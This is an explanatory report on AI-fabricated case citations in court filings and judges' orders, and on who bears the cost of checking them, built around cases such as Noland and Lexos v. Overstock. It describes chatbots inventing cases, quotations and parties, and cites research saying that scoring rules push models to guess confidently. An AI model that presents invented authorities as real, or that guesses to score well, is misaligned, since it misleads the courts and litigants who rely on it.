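# Who Checks AI Errors: The Verification Burden on Courts, Journals, Funders and Agencies

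## Who checks AI-assisted work, and what checking costs

The verification burden of a document is the time, money and attention needed to establish whether its statements are true and its sources real. Courts, scientific journals, research funders and government agencies all act on documents that outsiders send them. Most have long relied on submitters to do the bulk of the checking, then checked a little themselves and trusted the rest. Generative AI strains this arrangement because it lets people produce a long and apparently well-sourced document without opening any of the sources. If the submitter does not check it, opposing lawyers, judges, editors, reviewers or agency staff have to, or nobody does.

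### One invented case

*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), an order in a patent lawsuit from the US District Court for the District of Kansas, gives an unusually full account of how this happens. Overstock had asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had worked from an incomplete definition of a key patent term. On 28 June 2025 one of Lexos's lawyers, with more than thirty years in practice, drafted a response and then asked ChatGPT for case law to support it. The output included a nonexistent case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, with a docket number, a database number, a date, a page and a made-up quotation describing the exclusion of evidence as "an extreme sanction".

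The lawyer meant to check the citations but did not. A junior colleague added exhibit numbers and corrected typing errors. Local counsel, whose signature the court requires on papers from out-of-state lawyers, received the brief on the day it was due, read it through and saw nothing suspicious. Two more lawyers, including the lead attorney, allowed their names on the brief without reading it. Overstock's lawyers were the first to look up the authorities, and attached a table of the bad ones to their reply. The judge did not learn of the problem until months later because nothing in the docket entries indicated it.

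The judge then had to establish that the cited case did not exist. The docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that the same judge had handled. The court's records showed no suit against Topeka by anyone named Hockett, and Westlaw, a commercial legal database, showed none in any other federal court. Ten other items in the brief needed similar checking, and the order runs to 36 pages. The judge fined the drafter $5,000 and the two lawyers who had not read the brief $3,000 each.

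### Why false text looks sound

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, first learn to reproduce the patterns in a huge body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this stage leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. It shows that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only this stage should invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Legal citations seem similar, since the parties' names don't determine the volume and page.

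Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests give one point for a correct answer and none for that reply, so a model tuned to score well will guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people whose ratings steer this training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

The guess therefore looks the same as a fact. In the Kansas brief, the false authorities were, if anything, more convincing than the rest. The judge found them quite strong and highly specific to the dispute, while the lawyer's own material was generic or cited nothing. A precise, correctly formatted citation used to be fair evidence that somebody had looked up the case, and local counsel seems to have assumed this when reading the brief.

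### Five kinds of citation error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, sorts the errors in real court filings into five types. The researchers planted the table's wrong-page example in a test excerpt, and the other examples come from real filings.

| Error | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | *Hockett v. City of Topeka* | A database lookup |
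| Name mismatch: the reference leads to a different real case | A Westlaw number cited for *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A database lookup |
| Wrong page (an incorrect "pincite") | Page 511 cited for a passage on page 514 | The opinion, with its official page numbers |
| Misquotation | Words from *Daubert* that the Kansas brief credits to *Rodriguez-Felix* | The full text of the opinion |
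| Misrepresented content | *Liquid Dynamics*, cited in the Kansas brief for a rule it does not support | A reading of the opinion, and a judgment about it |

Checking that a cited case exists will catch a fabricated citation, but not a real source that does not support the claim. The Kansas brief cited *Liquid Dynamics*, a real case, for the rule that expert opinions based on partly incorrect patent definitions may be admissible. But in that case the appeal court upheld the exclusion of expert evidence that rested on an incorrect definition.

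According to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a lookup settles the first two types, but the other three require access to the opinion. In the United States, the federal courts' own system charges by the page, and commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 a query. Free databases have gaps, so a failed search there does not prove a case fictitious. They also often lack the official page numbers, so checking a page reference may be impossible without the right subscription, though it takes only a moment with one. Canada has a free national database with nearly complete recent coverage, so a tribunal there could reasonably tell a litigant that checking whether a case exists takes "a simple search".

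### Where an error can be caught

The submitter can catch an error, as can the opposing party, the recipient's staff, the decision-maker, an appeal body or, after publication, an outsider. A check's pass-through rate is the share of errors that get past it.

Checking failed at several of these points in a London extradition appeal. In June 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), acting for the Romanian courts that wanted two people returned, prepared a document citing two cases that do not exist. The judge, Sweeting (2026), traced what followed in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*. The CPS lawyer reviewing the document did not check it properly, and nine days later junior counsel repeated the two cases in a second document. In September another judge, deciding on the papers, gave permission to appeal without noticing the error. About eight months passed before junior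 counsel failed to find the cases and told the CPS, shortly before the other side's lawyers did the same.

CPS managers then checked 78 other cases by the same lawyer, found no similar problem and judged the risk of a repeat to be low. Fines do not account for the work this review took. In November, Rose (2026) reported in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the service had again cited a fictitious authority.

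Opposing parties have the best reason to check citations, since a fake one discredits the other side. They have no general duty to check, although UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* identifies a trend in recent rulings towards expecting every party to check every other party's citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, opposing counsel learned of the fabricated citations only after the appeal court demanded an explanation for them.

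Law clerks, the lawyers who assist judges, also catch some errors. Forrest, a former federal judge whom Martinson (2025) interviewed for *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist*, recalled clerks finding that a cited source said something quite different from what the filing claimed. This was a common fault before chatbots. Other judges check citations themselves. In an opinion excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court said it found non-existent citations by looking up the key cases by hand, without Westlaw's automatic tool. Few judges have time to do this. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a Texas judge with one of the country's busiest dockets, who had "scant resources to spare" for the task.

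Outsiders can find errors long after a document is filed. When Liu and colleagues ran checking software on federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, it found more than ten mistakes that the human authors had missed, such as a citation to volume 216 of a law report for a case in volume 276.

### Caught errors and actual errors

As those old briefs show, the number of errors caught depends on both how many were made and how thoroughly someone checked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court records 30 false citations in a year. It could have received 40 and missed a quarter of them, or received 300 and missed nine in ten. If the court hired more clerks, its count would rise even if the filings stayed the same.

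Charlotin warns that *AI Hallucination Cases*, the most widely used database of court decisions on the subject, does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones, so it may count some incidents that were not AI errors while also missing real ones.

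The same problem affects any profile of the offenders. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society of 114 cases involving US lawyers from Charlotin's database found that 90% of the law firms were solo practices or small firms. Small firms may well make more of these errors because they have fewer people to check a draft. Large firms' errors may also get past opponents and judges more often, or their opponents may settle the matter quietly. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

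### When skipping the check pays

The chance of being caught also matters to the submitter. Someone who looks only at cost will skip checking when

*cost of checking > chance of being caught × penalty*

In another example with invented numbers, checking a brief takes a lawyer two hours, which costs $400 at $200 an hour. An unchecked brief has a 50% chance of containing a false citation, and if it does, there is a 20% chance that someone notices. The chance of being caught is therefore 10%. With a penalty of $5,000, the expected loss is $500, so checking is worthwhile. If the lawyer switches to a better model and only 10% of unchecked briefs contain a false citation, the chance of being caught drops to 2% and the expected loss to $100, so the lawyer stops checking. Only a penalty above $20,000 would restore the incentive. Better models therefore weaken the incentive to check unless penalties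 or detection rates rise enough to compensate.

Most actual fines are below that level. The Kansas judge surveyed similar cases and found penalties from $500 to $31,000. Besides being fined, the drafter in Kansas lost permission to appear in that court and had to report the matter to state disciplinary authorities. Garner, who writes on legal language for the *ABA Journal*, thinks such consequences change behaviour where advice did not. Judges and bar associations urged lawyers for decades to double-check citations, but lawyers often ignored them because checking takes time.

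*Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) examines how well Rule 11, the federal rule under which a signature certifies a reasonable inquiry into facts and law, can deter unchecked filings. The first federal sanction for AI-invented cases, in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, was supposed to be a cautionary tale, but the number of known incidents has kept growing. That growth could mean that penalties do not deter, or that many more people now draft with AI. Penalties also cannot deter submitters who do not know the risk exists. The Kansas drafter claimed to be a novice with ChatGPT, and courts have found that litigants without a lawyer are often unaware that AI can fabricate cases.

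### What the recipient pays

A judge whom Above the Law's *The Real Error Is Human* (2025) quotes called the underlying problem a "creation-response imbalance": one party can create a fake brief with a click, and the opponent and the court must then go through it point by point. The size of that task is roughly

*recipient's burden = submissions × checkable claims per submission × minutes per claim*

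Suppose that a court receives 100 briefs a month with 20 citations each, and that a citation takes three minutes to check on average. Checking them all takes 100 hours. If AI drafting increases this to 150 briefs with 30 citations each, and each citation takes four minutes, checking takes 300 hours. These numbers are invented too, but Liu and colleagues found two of the three factors moving in this direction. Newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document and cite more obscure cases, which are harder to verify. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited over 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for versions of GPT-4o.

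This formula does not include the error rate, because a recipient who does not know which citations are false has to check them all. At a 5% error rate, 100 hours of checking in the first example would find 100 errors, or one per hour. At 1%, 300 hours of checking in the second would find 45, at nearly seven hours each. When errors take that long to find, a recipient will be tempted to check only a sample, and will then miss more of them.

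### Errors and volume

The burden of errors is the work of finding false or misrepresented material and dealing with the consequences, such as the Kansas judge's 36 pages. The separate burden of volume is the work of reading, answering and deciding more submissions, and it would remain even if every citation were correct.

Better AI may already be reducing one part of the checking burden, the work of catching invented citations. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of legal question answering in Thai, counted how often models invent the statute sections they cite from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of 6,157 and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692, while a family of small Thai models invented between 2% and 24%. The count covers only whether a section exists, which is the easiest thing to check, and not whether it supports the answer. Recipients also cannot choose which model a submitter uses. Liu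 and colleagues tested the default models on ChatGPT's free tier and found that the share of false case citations fell from around 25% with early versions to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

Such improvements don't reduce the burden of volume and may well increase it. Liu and colleagues compare legal drafting to the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. As briefs become cheaper to write, people are likely to file more of them. Even when a court can trust every citation in a brief, it still has to weigh the argument and write a decision.

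## Fabricated case citations in a California appeal: Noland v. Land of the Free

Sylvia Noland worked as a leasing agent for the owners of two Los Angeles properties. She sued them on 25 grounds, most of them about pay, and lost without a trial. Her appeal raised no new question of law, and the three California Court of Appeal judges who decided it would not normally have published their opinion. They published it in September 2025 because her lawyer's briefs contained citations invented by AI. *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025) was the first decision by a California court on such citations. Much of the later interest in it concerns a side issue, whether the opposing lawyers should have noticed them.

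### Twenty-one false quotations

Of the 23 case quotations in Noland's opening brief, 21 were fabricated, and the reply brief contained many more. A few of the cited cases do not exist, but most are real cases that do not contain the quoted words or support the point. The brief relied on *Schimmel v. Levin* to explain the purpose of a rule on summary judgment, the procedure for ending a case without a trial, but *Schimmel* never mentions summary judgment. The brief also quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", but that opinion concerns a property broker and legal fees, and contains neither "frivolous" nor "tactics". Checking only whether each case existed would have missed most of the fabrications, so the judges had to look for the quoted words in the opinions themselves.

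Noland's brief used *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, one of the cases that seem not to exist, to attack the defendants' lawyer. The lawyer had asked for a postponement, swearing that a car had run him over on his scooter, and the brief cited *Goldstine* as a case in which a court punished similar false claims of hardship. He seems not to have looked up the case, even though he had a personal reason to.

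Noland's lawyer wrote the first drafts himself, had ChatGPT "enhance" them and ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He then filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions. He told the court he had not known AI could invent sources. The judges believed him but noted that the State Bar of California had warned lawyers about false AI output in November 2023.

### The sanction and the refused fees

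The judges found the fabrications themselves and, before the hearing, ordered the lawyer to explain why they should not penalise him. They wrote that they first tried to track down the fabricated authorities and then had to research the issues "without plaintiff's assistance". They called the time this took excessive but did not say how many hours they spent.

To set the sanction, the judges looked at earlier penalties for frivolous appeals. Another California court had reported in 2013 that these ranged from $6,000 to $12,500, generally based on the court's cost of processing such an appeal. The *Noland* judges thought those costs had "undoubtedly increased" since then. They still chose $10,000, which they called conservative, because the lawyer had not meant to deceive anyone and had expressed remorse. The money went into the court's general fund and probably did not cover the full cost.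 The lawyer also had to give his client a copy of the opinion, and the court's clerk sent one to the State Bar.

The court thought the fabrications would justify dismissing the appeal, but nothing suggested that Noland knew about them, and the defendants had already answered her arguments. It therefore decided the appeal on its merits, and she lost.

The defendants then asked for all their legal fees. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, but California courts can make an exception for a frivolous appeal. The judges refused because the defendants had not alerted the court to the fabrications and had not filed a declaration stating their fees. The defendants apparently learned of the fabrications only from the court's order.

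Commentators mostly focused on the first reason. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) described the decision as possibly the first to touch on a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations, and reported that the defendants had lost both fees and costs because they did not detect them. The court did award the defendants their ordinary appellate costs, and it might have refused their fees anyway because they did not say how much they had spent. A law library blog at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) was more careful, calling the loss of fee awards a potential danger. The court did not say that the defendants had broken any duty, and it accepted that awarding fees to opposing counsel would be appropriate in some cases.

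### The expectation that opponents will check

Other judges have told parties more directly to flag an opponent's errors. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, a 2025 case in a federal court in Texas, the city failed to point out its opponent's fictitious citations. The judge's order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*, did not treat this as deserving a sanction but told all parties to alert the court to such errors. Otherwise, the judge warned, they might go undetected and lead to "an outcome unsupported by law". A federal judge in Mississippi quoted that warning in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* and told parties that from then on the court would expect them to be diligent in flagging AI misuse.

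The Minnesota judge who found non-existent citations by looking up the key cases by hand gave a more practical reason in *Nuvola v. Wright* in November 2025. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases in the brief he was answering. If he had, the judge could have taken their non-existence into account at the hearing, but she discovered it alone afterward. She wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense" and that answering an opponent's argument includes "a basic cite-check". She did not sanction the opposing lawyer, but she referred the lawyer who had filed the citations to the state's disciplinary office.

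New York appeal judges were sharper in person in *Landberg v. City of New York*, when they questioned two lawyers whose opponent had filed a brief with apparent fabrications. The lawyer for a property owner said he had not noticed that a legal principle was wrong, and promised to check every case in future, even those cited for general rules. The city's lawyer said she had read all the briefs but had concentrated on the issue that concerned her client. The judges had expected her to report the errors too, although the argument was not aimed at the city.

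April Dawson, an associate dean at North Carolina Central University School of Law, has followed these decisions since *Noland* and finds their language getting stronger. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*, for which she was interviewed, reports that the federal appeals court in Chicago has also faulted lawyers for missing an opponent's fake citations. *Dec v. Mullin*, *Flycatcher v. Affable* and *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* belong to the same run of cases. In *Withers*, both sides filed fabrications, which shows a weakness in relying on opponents to catch them, since a lawyer who does not check the citations in their own brief is unlikely to check the other side's.

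Joan Pablo Torres Campos went to court in California for shared custody of a dog. His former partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. His own lawyer answered the letter without noticing, then drafted a proposed court order that cited both cases as real, and the trial judge adopted it. Torres Campos appealed, arguing that the judge had relied on cases that do not exist. In March 2026 the appeal court agreed that this was an error but held that he had forfeited the point, because his lawyer had never objected and had drafted the order herself. The case gives limited support to a duty to check an opponent's citations, because the court faulted her for submitting the order "without verifying the citations", and by then the citations were in her own document.

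### The cost of a second check

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who founded The Volokh Conspiracy, at first thought lawyers should not have to check every citation their opponents make. They would read any case critical to the other side's argument anyway, but many citations support side points that nobody disputes, and checking those takes time the client pays for. Software shortens the work, but a lawyer still has to examine each item it flags, rule out a typing error, and write up the result for the court. Volokh still doubts that courts will sanction lawyers for missing an opponent's fabrications, but he has seen enough annoyed judges to advise anyone with Westlaw to run its checking tool on the other side's filings.

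Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, objects on principle to extending penalties to lawyers "whose own submissions are accurate," which he told the ABA Journal is somewhat of a slippery slope. The rules against false statements to a court apply to what a lawyer signs or presents. Dawson replies that representing a client properly has always included reading the cases the other side relies on.

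In the previous section's invented example, checking a brief cost $400, one unchecked brief in ten contained a false citation, and someone noticed a fifth of these. With a $10,000 penalty, as in *Noland*, a lawyer who skips the check faces an expected loss of $200, which is less than the cost of checking. If opponents began checking and the share noticed rose to 60%, the expected loss would be $600, and checking before filing would be cheaper.

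But the opponents would also be spending $400 on each brief, or $4,000 for every brief that contained a false citation. If the threat worked and submitters checked properly, nearly all of that money would go on sound briefs. Fee awards could not repay it, since there is no one to penalise when a brief is sound. In a case with several parties, such as *Landberg*, each might pay for the same check.

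A narrower duty would take much less work. A lawyer already has to read the cases on which an opponent's argument depends in order to answer it, so reporting a fake among them adds little work. The "basic cite-check" in *Nuvola* may mean only this. Volokh's objection applies to the broader promise in *Landberg* to check every case, even those cited for general rules.

### What other courts have charged

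A payment to the court and a payment to the opponent compensate for different work, and *Noland* involved only a payment to the court. An award to the opponent is better evidence of the opponent's costs because its lawyers usually have to show what they spent, although their bill may cover much more than looking up citations.

The amounts vary widely. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers over AI-invented authorities that the court had found in a brief from the year before. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found the local counsel had also broken professional rules but did not fine him. He had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. An Illinois award was $59,500, nearly six times the *Noland* sanction. In the earlier example with better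 models, a sanction had to reach $20,000 to make checking worthwhile. The Illinois award is well above that amount, and the *Noland* sanction is half of it.

Courts also impose nonmonetary penalties. The *Noland* opinion cites an Alabama federal case, *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which the judge publicly reprimanded the lawyers responsible, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Their client, who had not written the brief, then needed new lawyers and so presumably bore part of the penalty.

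### Who finds the errors

Nobody seems to have published a count showing whether courts or opposing parties find more of the fabricated citations. The table sorts nine cases from this section and the previous one by who found the errors.

| Case | Who found the errors |
|---|---|
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* | Court |
| *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* | Court |
| *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* | Court |
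| *Nuvola v. Wright* | Court |
| *Landberg v. City of New York* | Court |
| The Delaware brief | Court |
| *Lexos v. Overstock* (the Kansas brief) | Opponent |
| Torres Campos's appeal | Opponent, after the trial judge had adopted the errors |
| *Tobosaru* (the London extradition appeal) | Submitter's own counsel, shortly before the opponent |

The court found the errors in six of the nine, but this is weak evidence about courts in general. Most of those six are well known because the opponent missed something, which is also why commentators collected them. A larger count from published decisions would have a similar problem, because when an opponent spots a fake citation early, the submitter may withdraw it and a judge may never write about it. This nearly happened in *Tobosaru*. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* notes that the prosecution left the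 two false cases out of its main written argument without explaining that anyone had identified them as false.

### Counting the decisions

Charlotin's database counts court decisions, so *Noland*, with dozens of false quotations and citations across two briefs, counts the same as a case with one bad reference. The database leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that the parties corrected without a ruling. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025 and a reported 2,184 by 10 October 2026, which means it grew by about five decisions a day.

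Yet the legal journalist Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that Charlotin has also found that such cases fell worldwide in 2026, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. If Charlotin had entered each decision as soon as a court issued it, 2026 would have produced about 1,472 decisions in less than ten months, a steep rise from 712 in all earlier years combined.

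The figures can agree if many of the additions were older decisions that he found late. Call the number of these *b*. The database would then hold 712 + *b* decisions from before 2026 and 1,472 − *b* from 2026. For 2026 to have fewer,

*1,472 − b < 712 + b, so b > 380*

More than a quarter of the additions would have to be old cases. The 2026 count stops in October, so comparing yearly rates instead raises the number of old cases to about 520, or over a third of the additions. Both figures are minimums because they treat every earlier decision as dating from 2025, and some are older. A backlog of that size is possible because the database's subject was attracting more attention every month.

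Charlotin may instead have meant that the monthly number peaked early in 2026 and then declined, which would fit the totals without any backlog. Choosing between these explanations would require a count by date of decision, which the two totals do not provide.

Even a real fall in decisions would be weak evidence of what lawyers were filing at the time. The Kansas brief was filed in June 2025 but not sanctioned until 2026, and the Delaware judge also took until the following year to rule. Decisions in 2026 therefore partly reflect how people used AI in 2025. Judges may also write fewer opinions about fake citations as the problem becomes less novel. In Britain, Lee's tracker reached 100 incidents in late October 2026, but this is a running total that includes suspected cases, so it cannot show whether decisions fell worldwide.

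### Certification rules

Courts have also tried to make filers check their work before submitting it. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certification rule. Under the draft, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced, filers would certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked all the generated text for accuracy, including the citations and legal analysis. If the certificate was false, the court could strike the document and sanction the person who signed it.

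The Fifth Circuit (2024) published comments from 17 people, including lawyers at large firms and at the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm. The court dropped the plan later in 2024, after critics argued that the existing rules were enough. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* makes the same argument against requirements to label AI use. Rule 11, the existing signature rule, was enough to punish the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*. Colorado's disciplinary system also suspended a lawyer in November 2023 over fictitious citations from ChatGPT, without an AI-specific rule.

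The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court in Denver, took the opposite approach. It opened a proposal for comment on 18 September 2026 and published its new rules on 20 November, according to its web page *FRAP and Local Rules*. From 1 January 2027, Henderson reports, lawyers and self-represented litigants who use AI must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. The Tenth Circuit is the first of the 13 federal appeals courts to adopt such a rule. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian news report drawing on Reuters, describes the September draft as also covering the legal analysis. The court's clerk told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted documents they had not checked.

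The clerk's explanation supports part of the critics' case. Lawyers who ignore one duty to check may sign a second declaration just as casually, and a certificate does not find errors. But it does make ignorance a poor excuse. Noland's lawyer thought that running his briefs through several AI systems counted as checking. A form requiring him to certify that a human had verified every quotation would have made clear that it did not, and he could not honestly have signed it. Such a form may help self-represented litigants even more, since many of them have never heard that AI invents cases.

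The rule's penalties may matter more than the certificate. The Tenth Circuit can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, or affirm or dismiss the appeal. It can also order fines and payment of some of the opponent's fees. Waiver would spare judges half of the extra work described in *Noland*, since they would still have to discover that the authorities were false but would not need to research the argument those authorities supported. The client would also lose an argument, however, and the *Noland* judges declined to dismiss the appeal partly because the client had done nothing wrong.

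Other courts have moved in the same direction. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025), an order from nine bankruptcy judges, had already warned that AI platforms are not reliable enough for legal writing. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports a June 2026 rule requiring people who file in Connecticut's courts to independently verify AI-produced citations and evidence or risk losing the whole case. Trial courts in the Fifth Circuit, including those of the judges in *Elizondo* and *Billups*, have acted without waiting for their appeals court. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* describes another such court's plan to extend its rule on verifying AI output to all litigants.

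### A false citation outside a brief

These rules cover documents that people file in court. But the second false citation from the Crown Prosecution Service, which came to light in October 2026, was in a senior Crown prosecutor's record of a decision in England to continue prosecuting a boy accused of raping his younger sister when he was 11. The record referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*, which does not exist. The boy, through his mother, was already challenging the decision in the High Court, whose judgment is [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin).

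In a witness statement dated 15 October, the prosecutor called the citation an error and said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers then tried to add a new ground to their challenge, arguing that the principles in the record did not come from that case either and were wrong in law. The judges found the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but rejected the new ground as unarguable. They held that what mattered was whether the principles were correct. The boy's lawyer accepted that several of them were uncontroversial, and the judges had already rejected the criticisms of the others.

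Noland's lawyer had tried a similar argument, that his legal points were sound even though the citations were wrong. The California judges answered that real cases he had not cited could not excuse his citing fake ones. However, the California court was choosing a penalty for the lawyer, while the English court was deciding whether a bad citation made the decision to prosecute unlawful.

The judgment does not explain how *R v J* got into the record, so the case is not a confirmed AI error. Rose reports that the court did not indicate it would take any action over the citation. When a prosecutor writes an internal record of this kind, no opposing lawyer checks it. The boy's lawyers could contest this one only because his family had gone to court over the decision.

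## Fabricated citations in judges' own orders

A judge's order is usually in force by the time both sides receive it, so a litigant who finds a false citation in it has to correct the court. Litigants did so in at least three American cases in 2024 and 2025. In a Georgia divorce, the false citations came from a lawyer. In federal lawsuits in New Jersey and Mississippi, the judges' own staff had used AI.

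### How a draft becomes an order

A US judge's "chambers" means the judge's office and the small staff who work there. Law clerks, often recent law graduates on short appointments, research the legal questions and write first drafts of many opinions, sometimes with help from law student interns. The judge revises and approves the draft, and staff or the court's clerk's office then enter it on the docket, the official list of documents in the case.

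Judges' chambers normally check the citations in a draft before docketing it. Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, described the process in a letter to the courts' administrators. He wrote that every draft opinion goes through several levels of review, including a commercial cite-checking tool that contains AI, and that law clerks verify the tool's work. Wingate (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi, described the same process a day later, in places almost word for word. Because the wording overlaps and both judges were explaining why the process had failed, the letters are weaker evidence of what chambers generally do than two independent accounts would be.

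According to The Volokh Conspiracy, judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders. The lawyer submits a proposed order, worded as if the judge had written it, and the judge can sign, change or reject it. This saves the judge a lot of writing but makes errors easier to miss. Judges expect a brief to argue one side and may look for flaws in it, whereas a proposed order is ready to sign. If the lawyer copies a false citation from the brief into the order and the judge signs without looking it up, the citation becomes part of the court's reasoning. The trial judge in the California dog custody case adopted citations to two fake cases this way.

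### Shahid v. Esaam

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in Georgia in April 2022. He notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, a public notice that courts allow when the person suing cannot find the other party. The court granted the divorce that July. Shahid, who had moved to Texas after they separated, asked the court in October 2023 to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her.

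The husband's lawyer answered with seven citations, all apparently to cases that do not exist. The trial judge refused Shahid's request in an order that relied on two of them. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals noted that the lawyer appeared to have drafted the order, but it made no finding about who had put the fictitious cases into it (Watkins, 2025). Another of the seven, *Reynolds v. Reynolds*, has the same name as a real Georgia case that Shahid relied on, so anyone searching by name alone could have mistaken the false citation for a real one.

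Shahid pointed out the two fictitious cases in the order when she applied to appeal. The Court of Appeals of Georgia allowed the appeal that July (*Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, 2024), and she raised the point again in her brief, but the husband's lawyer did not respond to it. Of the 15 citations in the lawyer's new brief, seven were to non-existent cases and four were to irrelevant real ones. The lawyer cited one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees for the appeal, which Georgia law does not allow.

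Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing, which would normally have been a serious gap in her appeal. Without one, a Georgia appeal court generally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The appeal judges held that the two fictitious cases rebutted that presumption. They cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing, because they could not meaningfully review the defective ruling. Shahid was in a better position than the man in the dog custody case, whose own lawyer had drafted the order in his case.

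The judges also ordered the husband's lawyer to pay Shahid $2,500, the maximum under their rules. Her legal costs are not public, but they may well have been higher, since the appeal took nearly a year after the court agreed to hear it. Twenty months after she asked to reopen her divorce, she had won only a new hearing on that request.

### The CorMedix opinion

On 30 June 2025, Judge Neals refused to dismiss a New Jersey lawsuit in which shareholders accused the drug company CorMedix of lying about one of its products. A law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT to research the opinion. According to Neals, the intern did this without permission, told nobody and broke the rules of both the chambers and the law school. An early draft then went onto the docket by mistake, before the usual review and cite-check.

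CorMedix's lawyers found the errors and described them in a letter to Neals on 22 July. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* lists three decisions that the opinion cited in the shareholders' favour, although the judge in each had ruled for the defendant company. The opinion also contained five quotations or phrases that do not appear in the cases it credited, and it attributed to CorMedix or its chief executive two statements that nobody had accused them of making. Finding most of these errors required reading the cited cases and the shareholders' complaint.

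Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and issued a new one on 19 August, which reached the same result. That October, Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, objected in a letter to Neals that the new opinion did not mention the old one (Grassley, 2025). Neals replied that a footnote did acknowledge it.

Neals also wrote that the quick withdrawal had avoided irreparable harm to the litigants. But the opinion had been on the docket for 23 days, and shareholders suing another drug company had already cited it as authority. That company's lawyers, at Cooley, pointed out some of the errors, and the shareholders' lawyers said they would withdraw the citation. Defence lawyers in both cases therefore spent time on errors that came from the judge's chambers.

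### The Mississippi order

On 20 July 2025 Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. One of his law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to summarise public documents from the case and help draft the order. Wingate, like Neals, said an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review.

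Many of the errors concerned the case itself. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and two officials whom nobody had sued in the roles it gave them. It attributed four phrases to the law, such as "critical race theory", that do not appear in it. It also cited sworn statements from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist. Citation software would not catch an invented plaintiff, but the parties would recognise one. The Clarke County Tribune reports that both sides noticed the errors. After consulting the plaintiffs, who had won the order, the state asked for a correction two days after it was issued.

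Wingate replaced the order the next day with a corrected version that carried the original date, and removed the first version from public view. The state asked him to restore the first version to the docket as a superseded order. He refused, calling the mistakes "clerical" and saying no further explanation was warranted. In his letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) contrasted this with another of Wingate's cases, in which a magistrate judge had required a lawyer to explain under oath how non-existent authorities got into a brief. Wingate answered that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information rather than an error in the core legal reasoning.

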